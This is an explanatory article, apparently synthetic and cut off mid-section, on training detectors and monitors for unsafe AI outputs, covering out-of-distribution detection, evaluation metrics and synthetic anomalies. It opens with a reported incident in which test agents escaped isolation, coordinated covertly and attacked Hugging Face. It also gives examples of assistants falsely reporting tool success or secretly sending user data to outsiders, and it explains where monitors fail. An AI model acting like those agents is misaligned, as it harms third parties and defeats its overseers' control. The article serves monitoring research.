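# Synthetic out-of-distribution data for training detectors of unsafe AI outputs

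## The problem of catching unsafe outputs that no one has seen before

An output monitor is a program that reads what an AI system produces, such as a reply to a user or a command it is about to run, and flags anything that looks unsafe so the developer can block it or send it to a human reviewer. Developers usually train monitors on kinds of harm already found and labelled, but AI systems also misbehave in ways that nobody has listed. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,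 2026). About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

This behaviour was unforeseen, but OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning had no chance to catch it because they were not running on these tests, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI believes that the monitoring it had in place by August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may partly reflect hindsight, since OpenAI had by then used its investigation to make its monitor better at finding these kinds of behaviour. The next incident will be a harder test because, as OpenAI warns, "future incidents may not resemble this one".

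### Why the examples are missing

A classifier trained on conversations that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe, and used as a monitor, is usually called a guard model. It gives each new conversation a score, typically the probability that the conversation is unsafe, and the system flags any conversation that scores above a threshold the developer chooses.

A guard model can miss a new kind of failure that superficially resembles training examples labeled safe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes an assistant that can call outside tools, such as one that adds items to a to-do list. In the guard model's training data, every such call succeeds and every such conversation is labeled safe. When a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked, the guard model classifies the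 response as safe, because nothing in its training distinguished honest reports of tool calls from false ones.

More labelled data would fix that particular case but not the general problem, because developers can label an example of a failure only after somebody has seen or imagined it. They can then train on it, but it is no longer unforeseen. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that nobody can feasibly model every unknown distribution from which a strange input might come. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) make the practical point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* that real inputs are too varied and unpredictable for anyone to collect a representative set in advance.

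Testing has the same problem, because any failure that researchers can put into a test set is already known. The best they can do is simulate unknown failures. In their benchmark MOOD, Feng and colleagues keep several known kinds of failure out of a monitor's training data and then check whether the monitor detects them.

### In-distribution, near-OOD and far-OOD

Machine-learning researchers call data in-distribution if they resemble the data treated as normal in the detector's training, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a source, or are of a kind, that was absent from training. The related terms "anomaly detection" and "novelty detection" developed in separate research communities, but Salehi and colleagues find that the two overlap so much that people use the names interchangeably.

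OOD data can be close to the normal data or far from it. For a detector trained on the politics and sports pages of a newspaper, a new match report is in-distribution. A gardening column from the same paper is near-OOD because it shares the domain (newspaper prose) but belongs to a category missing from the training data. A hotel review is far-OOD because it comes from another domain. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) uses a very similar setup. It takes the seven most popular categories of a news collection as normal data, includes the remaining categories in its near-OOD data, and uses reviews of films, hotels and restaurants as far-OOD data.

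Near-OOD examples are generally harder to detect, and they probably matter more here. An assistant that deceives its user does so in the same language and layout as one that tells the truth, so its deception is closer to near-OOD than far-OOD data. A detector can score well on far-OOD data by picking up a superficial change of style. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of more than 30 detection methods, reports that critics made this complaint about early benchmarks and that recent work has shifted towards near-OOD tests.

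An output is OOD only relative to a particular set of training data. Once the developer adds gardening columns to the normal data, the next gardening column is in-distribution. Whether an output counts as OOD also depends on how difference is measured. A definition that Salehi and colleagues trace to 1969 describes an outlier as a sample that deviates "markedly" from the others, and they point out that it doesn't specify how to measure the deviation or how much of it is enough. The choice of measure matters for text because two texts can mean the same thing with almost no words in common, and adding one "not" can reverse a text's meaning.

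### Unusual and unsafe

None of these definitions mentions harm, so an output can be strange but harmless, or familiar but dangerous. The table gives an example of each combination for an assistant whose normal training data are everyday English conversations. The examples in the lower row follow test sets that Feng and colleagues built.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A correct recipe for lentil soup | A fluent, ordinary-looking answer about a common medicine that gives a dangerous dose |
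| **Unusual** | A harmless conversation in Swahili | An assistant uses a tool to send a user's private data to an outsider and hides that it did so |

A perfect detector of unusual outputs would flag the whole lower row and nothing else. It would catch the hidden transfer of data, but it would also stop the Swahili speaker. It would miss the dangerous dose, because that answer reads like any other answer about medicine. A guard model might catch the dose if its labelled examples included bad medical advice, which is one reason a developer might want both kinds of detector.

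The value of unusualness as a warning depends on how a system's real traffic divides between familiar and unusual outputs, and between harmless and unsafe ones within each group. Users keep bringing new languages, file formats and in-jokes, so unusual outputs may be harmless far more often than unsafe. Developers can reduce the number of harmless outputs that count as unusual by adding examples of them to the normal data, but a reviewer has to clear those examples first.

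### Recall, false positive rate and AUROC

Most detectors give an output x a single score S(x), with higher scores for more suspect outputs, and flag x if S(x) exceeds a threshold t. Recall is the share of unsafe outputs that the detector flags, or P(S(x) > t | x is unsafe). The false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags, or P(S(x) > t | x is acceptable). Lowering t can raise either rate but never reduces it, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

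Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) explains that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal example. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%, and one that ranks every anomaly above every normal example has 100%.

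Another measure, FPR95, causes confusion because it has two opposite definitions. Yang and colleagues and Abbas and colleagues count normal data as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of anomalies that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of normal data. Lower is better, and recall on the anomalies is 100% minus FPR95. Hendrycks and colleagues count anomalies as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of normal data that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of anomalies.

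The two versions can differ greatly for the same detector. Suppose a test has 100 normal examples and 100 anomalies, and 90 of the anomalies score above every normal example while the other 10 score below every normal example. A threshold that accepts 95 of the normal examples lets through only those 10 anomalies, so FPR95 is 10% with normal data as the positive class. But to catch 95 anomalies, the threshold has to drop below the score of every normal example. The detector then flags all 100 normal examples, so FPR95 is 100% with anomalies as the positive class. The AUROC is 90% either way.

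A detector can also have a respectable AUROC and still be useless in practice. In one comparison, Abbas and colleagues used a toxicity classifier's confidence as the detector's score, with online comments as the normal data and programming problems as the anomalies. The AUROC was 78.5%, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of the comments, the detector also accepted every programming problem.

A standard OOD test treats every OOD example as a case to catch, whether or not it is harmful. A high AUROC on such a test shows that the detector can tell OOD examples from in-distribution ones (the rows of the table above), but it isn't evidence that the detector can tell unsafe outputs from safe ones (the columns).

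### Rare harms and false alarms

Unsafe outputs are rare in ordinary use, which changes what a given recall and false positive rate mean in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that around 0.01% of messages, or 1 in 10,000, show possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency, and says such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. The figure counts messages that suggest a mental health emergency, not unsafe replies, but it shows that a developer may well care about events this rare.

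Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs and 1 in 10,000 is unsafe, so 100 are unsafe and 999,900 are safe. A detector with 40% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 40 of the unsafe outputs and misses 60. It also flags 9,999 safe outputs, so only about 0.4% of its 10,039 flags are correct. The assumed recall is close to what Feng and colleagues measured. At a 1% false positive rate, their guard model caught an average of 38.8% of failures across seven kinds left out of its training data.

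In general, if a share p of outputs is unsafe, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. Increasing recall from 40% to 100% in the example would raise the share of correct flags to only about 1%. To make half the flags correct at 40% recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 25,000. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that detects break-ins on computer networks: under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits the system's performance more than the ability to recognise an attack does.

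Laboratory tests can hide this because anomalies are far more common in them. Hendrycks and colleagues used one anomaly for every five normal examples. At that ratio, with 40% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

A detector can be worth running even if only 0.4% of its flags are correct. This one cuts a million outputs to about ten thousand, of which roughly 1 in 250 is unsafe, compared with 1 in 10,000 before. A slower, more expensive check, by a larger model or by people, can then cover only the flagged outputs. Whether that is affordable depends on the traffic, and the 60 missed cases never reach the second check. The 1% false alarm rate may also be optimistic. Feng and colleagues set their threshold on safe conversations of a familiar kind, so harmless but unfamiliar conversations could push the rate well above 1% in real use.

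### Three views of what to train on

A developer who has no examples of the next failure has to train the detector on something else. One approach is to train only on normal data and flag whatever fits badly. For example, the detector can flag inputs that are reconstructed poorly by a model trained to compress and reconstruct normal data. A second approach is to make synthetic anomalies, which stand in for real ones, by mixing normal examples together or perturbing them one at a time, and to train the detector to tell these from the originals. As with outlier exposure, which trains on auxiliary abnormal data, the hope is that training on some anomalies helps the detector catch others. A third approach, used by Abbas and colleagues, is to have a language model write the abnormal examples.

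Training a detector on normal data alone avoids having to guess what failures will look like, but it relies on the detector scoring dangerous departures from the normal higher than harmless ones. Many of these methods were first built for images, and it is still unclear whether they can do this on text and on agent transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning, actions and tool results. Training on synthetic anomalies gives the detector examples of what to flag, but it may learn to spot signs of how the examples were made, such as a clumsy splice or the habits of the model that wrote them. Researchers disagree about how closely these anomalies resemble real failures. Either kind of detector may recognise unusual outputs very well but catch unsafe ones only when they happen to be unusual, so the overlap between the two needs to be measured in real outputs.

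## The first view: learn what normal output looks like and flag the rest

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) makes the general case for detectors that learn from normal data alone. Anything that isn't normal counts as an anomaly, so two anomalies may have nothing in common, and labelled anomalies rarely represent the rest. Normal examples are far more common, so they are often easier to collect and verify.

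The case for this view is stronger in AI safety because there are attackers. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker needs only one kind of prompt that a guard model's training data missed, while the defender has to keep adding to a list of harms. A description of acceptable use doesn't need a new entry each time someone invents an attack.

They object to synthetic anomalies on the same grounds. Whoever makes the anomalies has to anticipate the threat, so the method needs what they call an "OOD oracle". For example, a developer who makes anomalies by swapping words may end up with a detector of swapped words. That detector would miss an assistant's fluent report of a task it never did, because the report contains no swapped words.

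### What normal-only detectors assume

Let p(x) be the probability density of normal data at x. Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as the points where p(x) is at or below some small value. Detectors trained only on normal data approximate this region, either by estimating p(x) or by computing a score that tends to rise as p(x) falls.

The definition doesn't describe anomalies, but detectors that rely on it still depend on an assumption about them. If q(x) is the density of anomalies, the best possible score ranks outputs by q(x)/p(x), which is how much more likely each output is among anomalies than among normal data. Ranking by low p(x) alone gives the same order if q(x) is constant, meaning that anomalies are equally likely everywhere, but it can give a different order if anomalies cluster. Ruff and colleagues point out that some well-known normal-only methods implicitly rely on a constant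 q(x), and that a more informed guess about anomalies can improve detection if it matches the real ones. The dispute with the makers of synthetic anomalies is therefore about whether anyone can guess future failures well enough to do better than assuming they are equally likely everywhere.

Setting the threshold requires no anomalies either. The developer scores normal examples not used for fitting and picks the value that 99% of the scores fall below. The false positive rate is then about 1% on outputs of the same kind.

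Ruff and colleagues note, however, that developers seldom have training data in which they can be confident every example is normal. If developers trained a detector on the million outputs in the earlier example without reviewing them first, it would learn to treat the 100 unsafe ones as normal.

### Perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. To build a perplexity detector, a developer trains the model on normal text, so that it predicts such text well. The perplexity of a text with tokens x₁, …, x_N is

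PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

If the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, as if each token were picked from two equally likely options. The detector flags texts whose perplexity exceeds the threshold.

The probabilities can also depend on what came before the text. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses perplexity to find intruders in computer logs, and computes the probability of each entry given earlier entries. An entry that is ordinary in itself can then score high because it is unlikely to follow the earlier ones. The equivalent for an assistant is to score a reply given the preceding conversation.

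Because perplexity is an average, a short anomaly may barely raise the perplexity of a long text. Four tokens, three with probability 1/2 and one with probability 1/1,000, have a perplexity of about 9.5. If the same rare token appears among 99 tokens with probability 1/2, the perplexity is only 2.13. *Good Enough to Learn* (2025), which looks for anomalies in logs from electronic control units, avoids this problem by judging tokens one at a time. It tests whether a token's perplexity exceeds a fixed threshold and whether the token is missing from the k tokens that the model ranked most likely.

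An output can also be improbable without being strange. *Oddballness* (Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz, 2024) gives the example of a deal in bridge. Each deal has a probability of about 1 in 5.36 × 10²⁸, yet nobody finds an ordinary deal weird. Similarly, if a thousand names would suit a story's hero equally well, each has a probability of 0.1% and none is odd. The paper proposes a score, also called oddballness, that aims to measure how strange a token is given the model's predictions, rather than just how improbable it is.

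### Mahalanobis distance

Other scores start from an embedding of the text, or from a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. Either way, each text becomes a vector z. The developer computes the mean μ of the vectors for n normal texts and their covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ and C = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

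The Mahalanobis distance of a new vector is

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) ),

and the detector flags vectors for which D(z) is large.

Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre in ordinary distance. But the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of only 0.5, so the Mahalanobis distances are

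D(2, 0) = √(2²/4) = 1 and D(0, 2) = √(2²/0.25) = 4.

A threshold of 3 would flag only (0, 2). Correlations between features also affect the score. If long answers in the normal data usually contain many caveats, a long answer with none can get a high score even though neither its length nor its lack of caveats is unusual on its own.

Using this distance is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the normal data, because D(z)²/2 equals the negative log of the Gaussian's density plus a constant. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) applies the distance to embeddings of a language model's inputs and outputs. It also proposes a relative version, which compares this distance with the distance to a second Gaussian fitted to background data.

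A Gaussian has only one centre, but normal text may form several clusters, which *Rainproof* (2022) identifies as the main drawback of Mahalanobis distance for text generation. If the normal data are cooking conversations and programming conversations, their mean may fall in an empty region between the two, and an output there will score close to zero. One remedy is to use several centres. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes a version that computes a centre for each labelled category of normal text, with a shared covariance matrix, and scores a new text by its distance to the nearest centre. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does the same with one centre for safe inputs and one for unsafe inputs, and flags anything far from both. It needs unsafe examples, so it isn't a normal-only detector.

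In high dimensions, most points in a Gaussian cluster lie in a thin shell around its centre. With 1,024 independent features that each have a variance of 1, almost every point is between 30 and 34 units from the centre. Ganguly and colleagues found that the embeddings of 10,000 safe texts closely followed this pattern. A text could therefore be unusual because it is too close to the centre, and a detector that flags only large distances would miss it. Similarly, a detector that flags only high perplexity would miss text that repeats one phrase over and over, since such text is very easy to predict.

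### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the normal data. The version in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every normal vector to length 1 and stores it. A new vector z, scaled in the same way, gets the score

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored vector. Apart from choosing k and the threshold, there is nothing to fit. The method also avoids inverting a covariance matrix, which can be numerically unstable.

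*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) explains how to set the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate. The developer finds the distance from each stored vector to its k-th nearest neighbour and sorts these distances. With 10,000 vectors and a target rate of 1%, the threshold is the 9,900th smallest distance. A larger k gives some protection against unsafe conversations mixed into the normal data. At k = 1, a single unsafe conversation makes any near copy of it look normal, while at k = 10 it would take ten similar ones.

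Ganguly and colleagues' detector, T3, uses more detailed information about neighbours. It embeds each text with three different models and computes four numbers from each embedding. Two describe whether the new text falls inside the neighbourhoods of safe reference texts, and how many of them. The other two describe which reference texts fall inside a neighbourhood around the new text. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the new text's nearest neighbours among the texts under test, so a text's score depends partly on the other texts tested with it. This could matter for a monitor that has to judge outputs one by one. T3 then models how the twelve numbers vary for safe text, using either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine.

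### One-class boundaries and isolation forests

One-class methods fit a boundary around the normal data without first estimating the density everywhere. Ruff and colleagues explain that detection requires only one boundary, so estimating the full density would waste limited data on a harder problem.

Support vector data description (SVDD) draws the smallest ball that holds most of the normal data. If φ(x) is the vector of features for output x, the method chooses a centre c and a radius R that minimise

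R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²).

The first term keeps the ball small, and the second penalises training examples that lie outside it. The developer sets ν, an upper limit on the share of training examples left outside, so ν = 0.01 allows at most 1%. SVDD flags a new output x if it falls outside the ball (‖φ(x) − c‖² > R²).

The one-class support vector machine instead separates the normal data from the origin with a flat boundary, placed as far from the origin as possible. The two methods are equivalent when they use a Gaussian kernel, a common measure of similarity that lets the boundary curve around the original data.

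Deep SVDD also trains the neural network that produces φ(x), by pulling the features of normal examples towards a centre. The network can then reach a perfect training score by mapping every input, including anomalies, to the centre. Salehi and colleagues report that Deep SVDD does this when it is trained for too long. Developers can prevent this by, for example, keeping the embedding fixed.

Each tree in an isolation forest takes a random sample of the training data, cuts it in two at a random value of a randomly chosen feature, and repeats the process on the pieces. Points far from the others tend to end up alone after a few cuts. In an illustration that Salehi and colleagues reproduce, a normal point takes twelve cuts to isolate and an anomaly takes four. The detector averages the number of cuts over many trees and flags outputs with a low average.

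### Autoencoders and the bottleneck

An autoencoder consists of an encoder e, which turns an input x into a code, and a decoder d, which tries to rebuild x from the code. Training adjusts both to minimise the average reconstruction error on normal data, and the same error then serves as the anomaly score:

S(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖².

Without some restriction, the autoencoder could copy its input and rebuild everything perfectly. The usual restriction is a bottleneck, a code with far fewer numbers than the input. To rebuild normal data from this short code, the autoencoder has to exploit regularities in the data, and the hope is that anomalies lack those regularities.

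Salehi and colleagues split this hope into two assumptions: that the autoencoder reconstructs new normal examples about as well as its training examples, and that it reconstructs anomalies less well. Training directly encourages the first, but its objective doesn't penalise reconstructing anomalies well, so the second depends on the bottleneck.

Suppose the normal data are points on the line y = x between (0, 0) and (10, 10). The best linear autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck records only the position along the line. It rebuilds (3, 3) perfectly, but it rebuilds (3, 1) as (2, 2), the closest point on the line, with a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2. It also rebuilds (50, 50) perfectly, although this point is far outside the training data.

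The encoder could discard the difference between x and y because that difference is always zero in the normal data. The detector therefore flags (3, 1), where x and y differ, but misses (50, 50), where they are equal. So a small bottleneck is not enough. The decoder must be able to produce the full variety of normal data, or ordinary outputs will get high errors, and anything else it can produce must be harmless. An anomaly that follows the same rules as normal data will get through, which for an assistant could include a false report of success with the same structure as an honest one.

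Some designs restrict the decoder further. Mem-AE, which Salehi and colleagues describe, stores a set of typical normal patterns and makes the decoder work from a weighted combination of a few of them. In the example, this would keep reconstructions between (0, 0) and (10, 10). The closest possible reconstruction of (50, 50) would be (10, 10), with an error of 40² + 40² = 3,200.

### What it means to rebuild a text

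The error formula subtracts one list of numbers from another, which works for images but not for words. For text, a developer has to choose what the model rebuilds, and that choice determines which anomalies the error can reveal.

If the model rebuilds tokens, the decoder gives each original token a probability based on the code, and the error is the average of −log P(xᵢ | e(x)). This resembles the logarithm of perplexity, except that the decoder works from a compressed version of the whole text. If the model rebuilds masked words, the developer hides some words and the model predicts them from the rest. The missing words make the task hard enough that the model doesn't need a bottleneck. The error measures how well each hidden word fits its context, so a fluent falsehood may have a low error.

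A model can also rebuild an embedding or a set of activations, and the error can again be measured by subtraction. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) does this with the activations that a language model produces at the end of its own response. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, which limits how many numbers in the code can be active, not how long the code is. For some models, it expands about 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which only about 100 are active for a typical input. The method groups safe examples into clusters with similar features. For each cluster, it learns which features to keep and makes small adjustments to the encoder and decoder. The detector assigns a new response to the nearest cluster, rebuilds its activations with that cluster's settings, and flags the response if the error is large. A simpler version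 skips the rebuilding and measures the distance to the cluster's centre, using only the features that are most often active in safe data.

Clustering helps because similar safe inputs tend to share the same active features, so each cluster is much simpler than the whole. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a limited number of safe examples is enough to estimate this structure for the simpler version. They say the proof does not establish whether unsafe outputs fall outside the structure, which also depends on what those outputs are like. In addition, any detector that works from embeddings or activations cannot find differences that are not represented in them.

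*Trajectory Guard* (2026) uses a recurrent autoencoder, a network that processes a sequence in order, to rebuild an agent's series of tool calls. A second training objective checks that the plan matches the task, because a well-formed series of steps may be the wrong one for the job. The project does not rely on normal data alone. It also uses a language model to insert faulty steps into valid sequences.

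### Who uses normal-only detectors

Normal-only detection is well established outside AI safety. Ruff and colleagues list card fraud, industrial faults and medical diagnosis among the uses of anomaly detection. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) describes how researchers use reconstruction error to find unusual driving. In computer security, the logs analyzed by the perplexity detectors have a small vocabulary and rigid formats, which probably makes anomalies easier to spot than in open conversation.

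Detectors that learn what normal output looks like sometimes still depend on examples of anomalies. *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces* (2023) trains language models on the sequences of requests that programs make to an operating system, and flags sequences with high perplexity. But it sets the threshold for each new behaviour using both normal examples and examples of that behaviour, which a developer would not have for an unforeseen failure.

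Ganguly and colleagues make the boldest case for applying this approach to language models. They fit T3 to about 40,000 safe texts from three collections of instructions and use it to screen prompts. They have also built it into vLLM, a program for running language models, where T3 can check a reply as often as every 20 tokens and stop the reply midway. They argue that adversarial prompts are OOD by definition, because an attacker must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for a request hidden in an encoding, but much less so for a dangerous question in plain English.

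Chen and colleagues make a narrower claim. They accept that a classifier trained on unsafe examples is better at separating the harms in their tests, but consider the normal-only detector's weaker performance acceptable when developers cannot rely on those examples to cover what will happen after release. They also suggest adjusting the score in each cluster with a small set of labelled examples, including 1% of the unsafe data, which means the detector no longer uses only normal output.

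## The second view: train on anomalies made by mixing or perturbing normal data

A detector trained only on normal data never sees an example it should reject. Nothing in training stopped the autoencoder described earlier from rebuilding (50, 50) perfectly, though that point is far outside its normal data. Supporters of synthetic anomalies want to add examples for the detector to reject, and they argue that even crude ones can provide the missing contrast.

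Suppose a developer copies each normal point on the line from (0, 0) to (10, 10), moves each copy up to 3 units in a random direction, and trains a classifier to tell the copies from the originals. To do this well, the classifier has to learn that x equals y in normal data and that the line stops at each end. It would then flag (3, 1), and also (11, 11), which the autoencoder would rebuild perfectly. The copies need to surround the normal data so closely that no looser rule separates the two, but they don't need to resemble any real failure.

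*Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar case for text. A classifier trained only on known categories learns boundaries between them that may not generalise to unknown ones. Developers then have to add a separate outlier detector or tune a threshold. If the training data include artificial outliers, the classifier can learn to reject unfamiliar text directly.

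### The outlier exposure loss

Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its abnormal examples from a real dataset, but the same loss works with synthetic ones. Suppose a classifier f gives a probability f_c(x) to each of K categories of normal data. Training minimises

average over normal (x, y) of [ −log f_y(x) ] + λ · average over outliers x′ of [ −(1/K) Σ_c log f_c(x′) ].

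The first term is the usual loss for classifying normal examples. The second is smallest when the classifier gives an outlier the same probability, 1/K, for every category. With four categories, an outlier with probabilities of 25% each adds 1.39 to the second term, while one with 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% adds 3.46. The weight λ was 1 in the text experiments. After training, the anomaly score is S(x) = −max_c f_c(x), so an input that fits no category well gets a high score.

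For their text tests, Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on three collections: posts from 20 discussion groups, questions sorted into 50 types (TREC), and film reviews labelled positive or negative (SST). They then trained each network a little further with Wikipedia sentences as outliers. The test anomalies came from ten other sources, including emails, restaurant reviews and image captions.

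| Normal data | AUROC before | AUROC after | False positive rate at 90% recall, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion groups | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC questions | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST film reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

These are large gains on sources the networks had not seen in training. However, most of the test anomalies are far-OOD, and the detectors may have learned to recognise where a text came from. One of the ten sources was IMDB, which, like SST, is a collection of film reviews. With SST as the normal data, outlier exposure raised the AUROC on IMDB from 54.3% to 85.9%, so the detector got much better at flagging harmless reviews for coming from a different collection.

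The method also works with perplexity detectors. The language model is trained on normal text as usual, and an extra loss term pushes its predictions on outlier text towards equal probability for every token. In tests on web text, this raised the AUROC of a word-level model from 81.2% to 99.2%. A character-level model improved from 77.5% to 86.3%, but it still flagged 89.4% of normal text when it caught 90% of anomalies.

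Detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the outlier text to be closer to the normal text. They explain that a network may otherwise learn easy cues that separate the two training sets and little else. In a separate experiment, giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies but made the detector slightly worse at catching noise.

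Hendrycks and colleagues favour real outliers over synthetic ones, but a developer may not have a suitable collection of strange assistant replies or agent transcripts. Mixing and perturbing require only the normal data the developer already has.

### What the classifier learns

A short calculation shows how much depends on the choice of synthetic anomalies. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of normal examples, with density p(x), and synthetic anomalies, with density q(x). (In the previous section, q was the density of real anomalies.) Let c(x) be the classifier's probability that x is normal. At each x, its expected loss is proportional to

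−p(x) log c(x) − q(x) log(1 − c(x)).

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to c(x) is zero, which gives p(x)/c(x) = q(x)/(1 − c(x)). The best possible classifier is therefore

c(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

If p = 0.001 and q = 0.01 at one output, c = 0.001/0.011, or about 0.09, and the detector flags it. If p = 0.000001 and q = 0.00000001 at a second output, c is about 0.99 and the detector accepts it, even though normal data are 1,000 times rarer there. A detector that used p alone would score the second output as far more anomalous. The classifier accepts it because synthetic anomalies are even rarer there than normal data, so it would also accept a real failure at a point where almost no synthetic anomalies fell.

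If p and q are both zero, the formula gives 0/0 and the loss doesn't determine the score. This happens at (50, 50) in the example above, because no copy moved more than 3 units. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends synthetic or auxiliary anomalies that cover the whole input space. For example, the developer could spread a tenth of the anomalies evenly. An even spread of all the anomalies would have a density of 0.0001, so a tenth of them would raise q at the second point to about 0.00001, and c there would fall from 0.99 to about 0.09. The first point would still get a score of about 0.10.

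Covering the space is much harder with text. Token strings sampled uniformly at random are nearly always gibberish, and a classifier can reject gibberish without learning how a good reply differs from a bad one. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that, similarly, learning to tell photographs from uniform noise is unlikely to teach an image classifier much about photographs of other things.

The same paper proves that ranking inputs by their density under the normal data is equivalent to ranking them with the best classifier between normal data and uniform noise. A density detector therefore also relies on a guess about what anomalies look like. This is one reply to Ganguly and colleagues' objection that training on synthetic anomalies requires somebody to anticipate the threat.

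Artificial anomalies were already a well-known heuristic when Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, gave them a mathematical justification, following their shorter *Density Level Detection is Classification* (2004). In the notation used here, they define an anomaly as a point where p(x)/q(x) is no greater than a chosen threshold ρ. If the training set has ρ synthetic anomalies for every normal example, the best classifier outputs

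p(x) / (p(x) + ρq(x)),

which is above 1/2 exactly when p(x)/q(x) is above ρ. With four synthetic anomalies per normal example, the classifier rejects any output at which normal data are less than four times as dense as synthetic anomalies. Changing the number of anomalies moves this threshold but doesn't change which outputs rank as more suspicious. Only a change in q does that.

Steinwart and colleagues also show how to compare detectors without real anomalies, by counting their mistakes on held-out normal data and on new samples from q. This helps developers choose between algorithms, but a low error rate means only that the detector has learned this particular q. Their justification holds if the developer chooses the sampling plan well, but the developer can't work out from the mathematics which plan will match future failures.

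Outlier exposure learns something slightly different, because its classifier also sorts the normal data into categories. Let m(x) be the probability of the likeliest category if x is normal. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the highest category probability that the best classifier would give. With equal weight on normal data and outliers, it is

1/K + c(x) · (m(x) − 1/K).

With 20 categories, suppose one post is almost certainly normal (c = 0.99) but fits two discussion groups equally well (m = 0.5). Its highest probability is about 0.50. Another post has an even chance of being an outlier (c = 0.5) but clearly belongs to one group if it is normal (m = 1). Its highest probability is about 0.53, so the detector ranks the first post as more suspicious. A monitor built this way could flag harmless replies because they combine two ordinary topics.

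These results describe an ideal classifier with unlimited data. A real network extrapolates from a limited sample, so it may reject a point far from every synthetic anomaly or accept one close to many of them. But in image experiments, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that several losses, including outlier exposure, performed similarly when they trained the networks identically. That suggests a developer should focus more on which anomalies to make than on which loss to use.

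### Averaging embeddings of normal text

Zhan and colleagues built a detector for dialogue systems, which have to recognise what a user wants (the "intent") and notice requests outside their scope. They used BERT, a language model, to turn each request into a vector of 768 numbers. They then picked two requests with different intents, with vectors h_α and h_β, and made a synthetic anomaly by taking a weighted average:

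h = θ h_β + (1 − θ) h_α, with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

The classifier has one output for each of the K known intents and one more for "unknown", and all the averages get the "unknown" label. Training adjusts BERT at the same time, which pulls the vectors for each known intent closer together. Zhan and colleagues also added ordinary sentences from other datasets, such as restaurant reviews and questions about encyclopedia articles. Each training batch had roughly one such sentence and four averages for every normal request.

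They tested the method on four collections of short requests and questions, leaving some intents out of training to serve as unknowns at test time. They report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of flags that are correct. The table gives F1 for unknown requests in CLINC150, which has 150 intents. The comparison method in the last column learned from known intents alone and flagged points in sparse regions.

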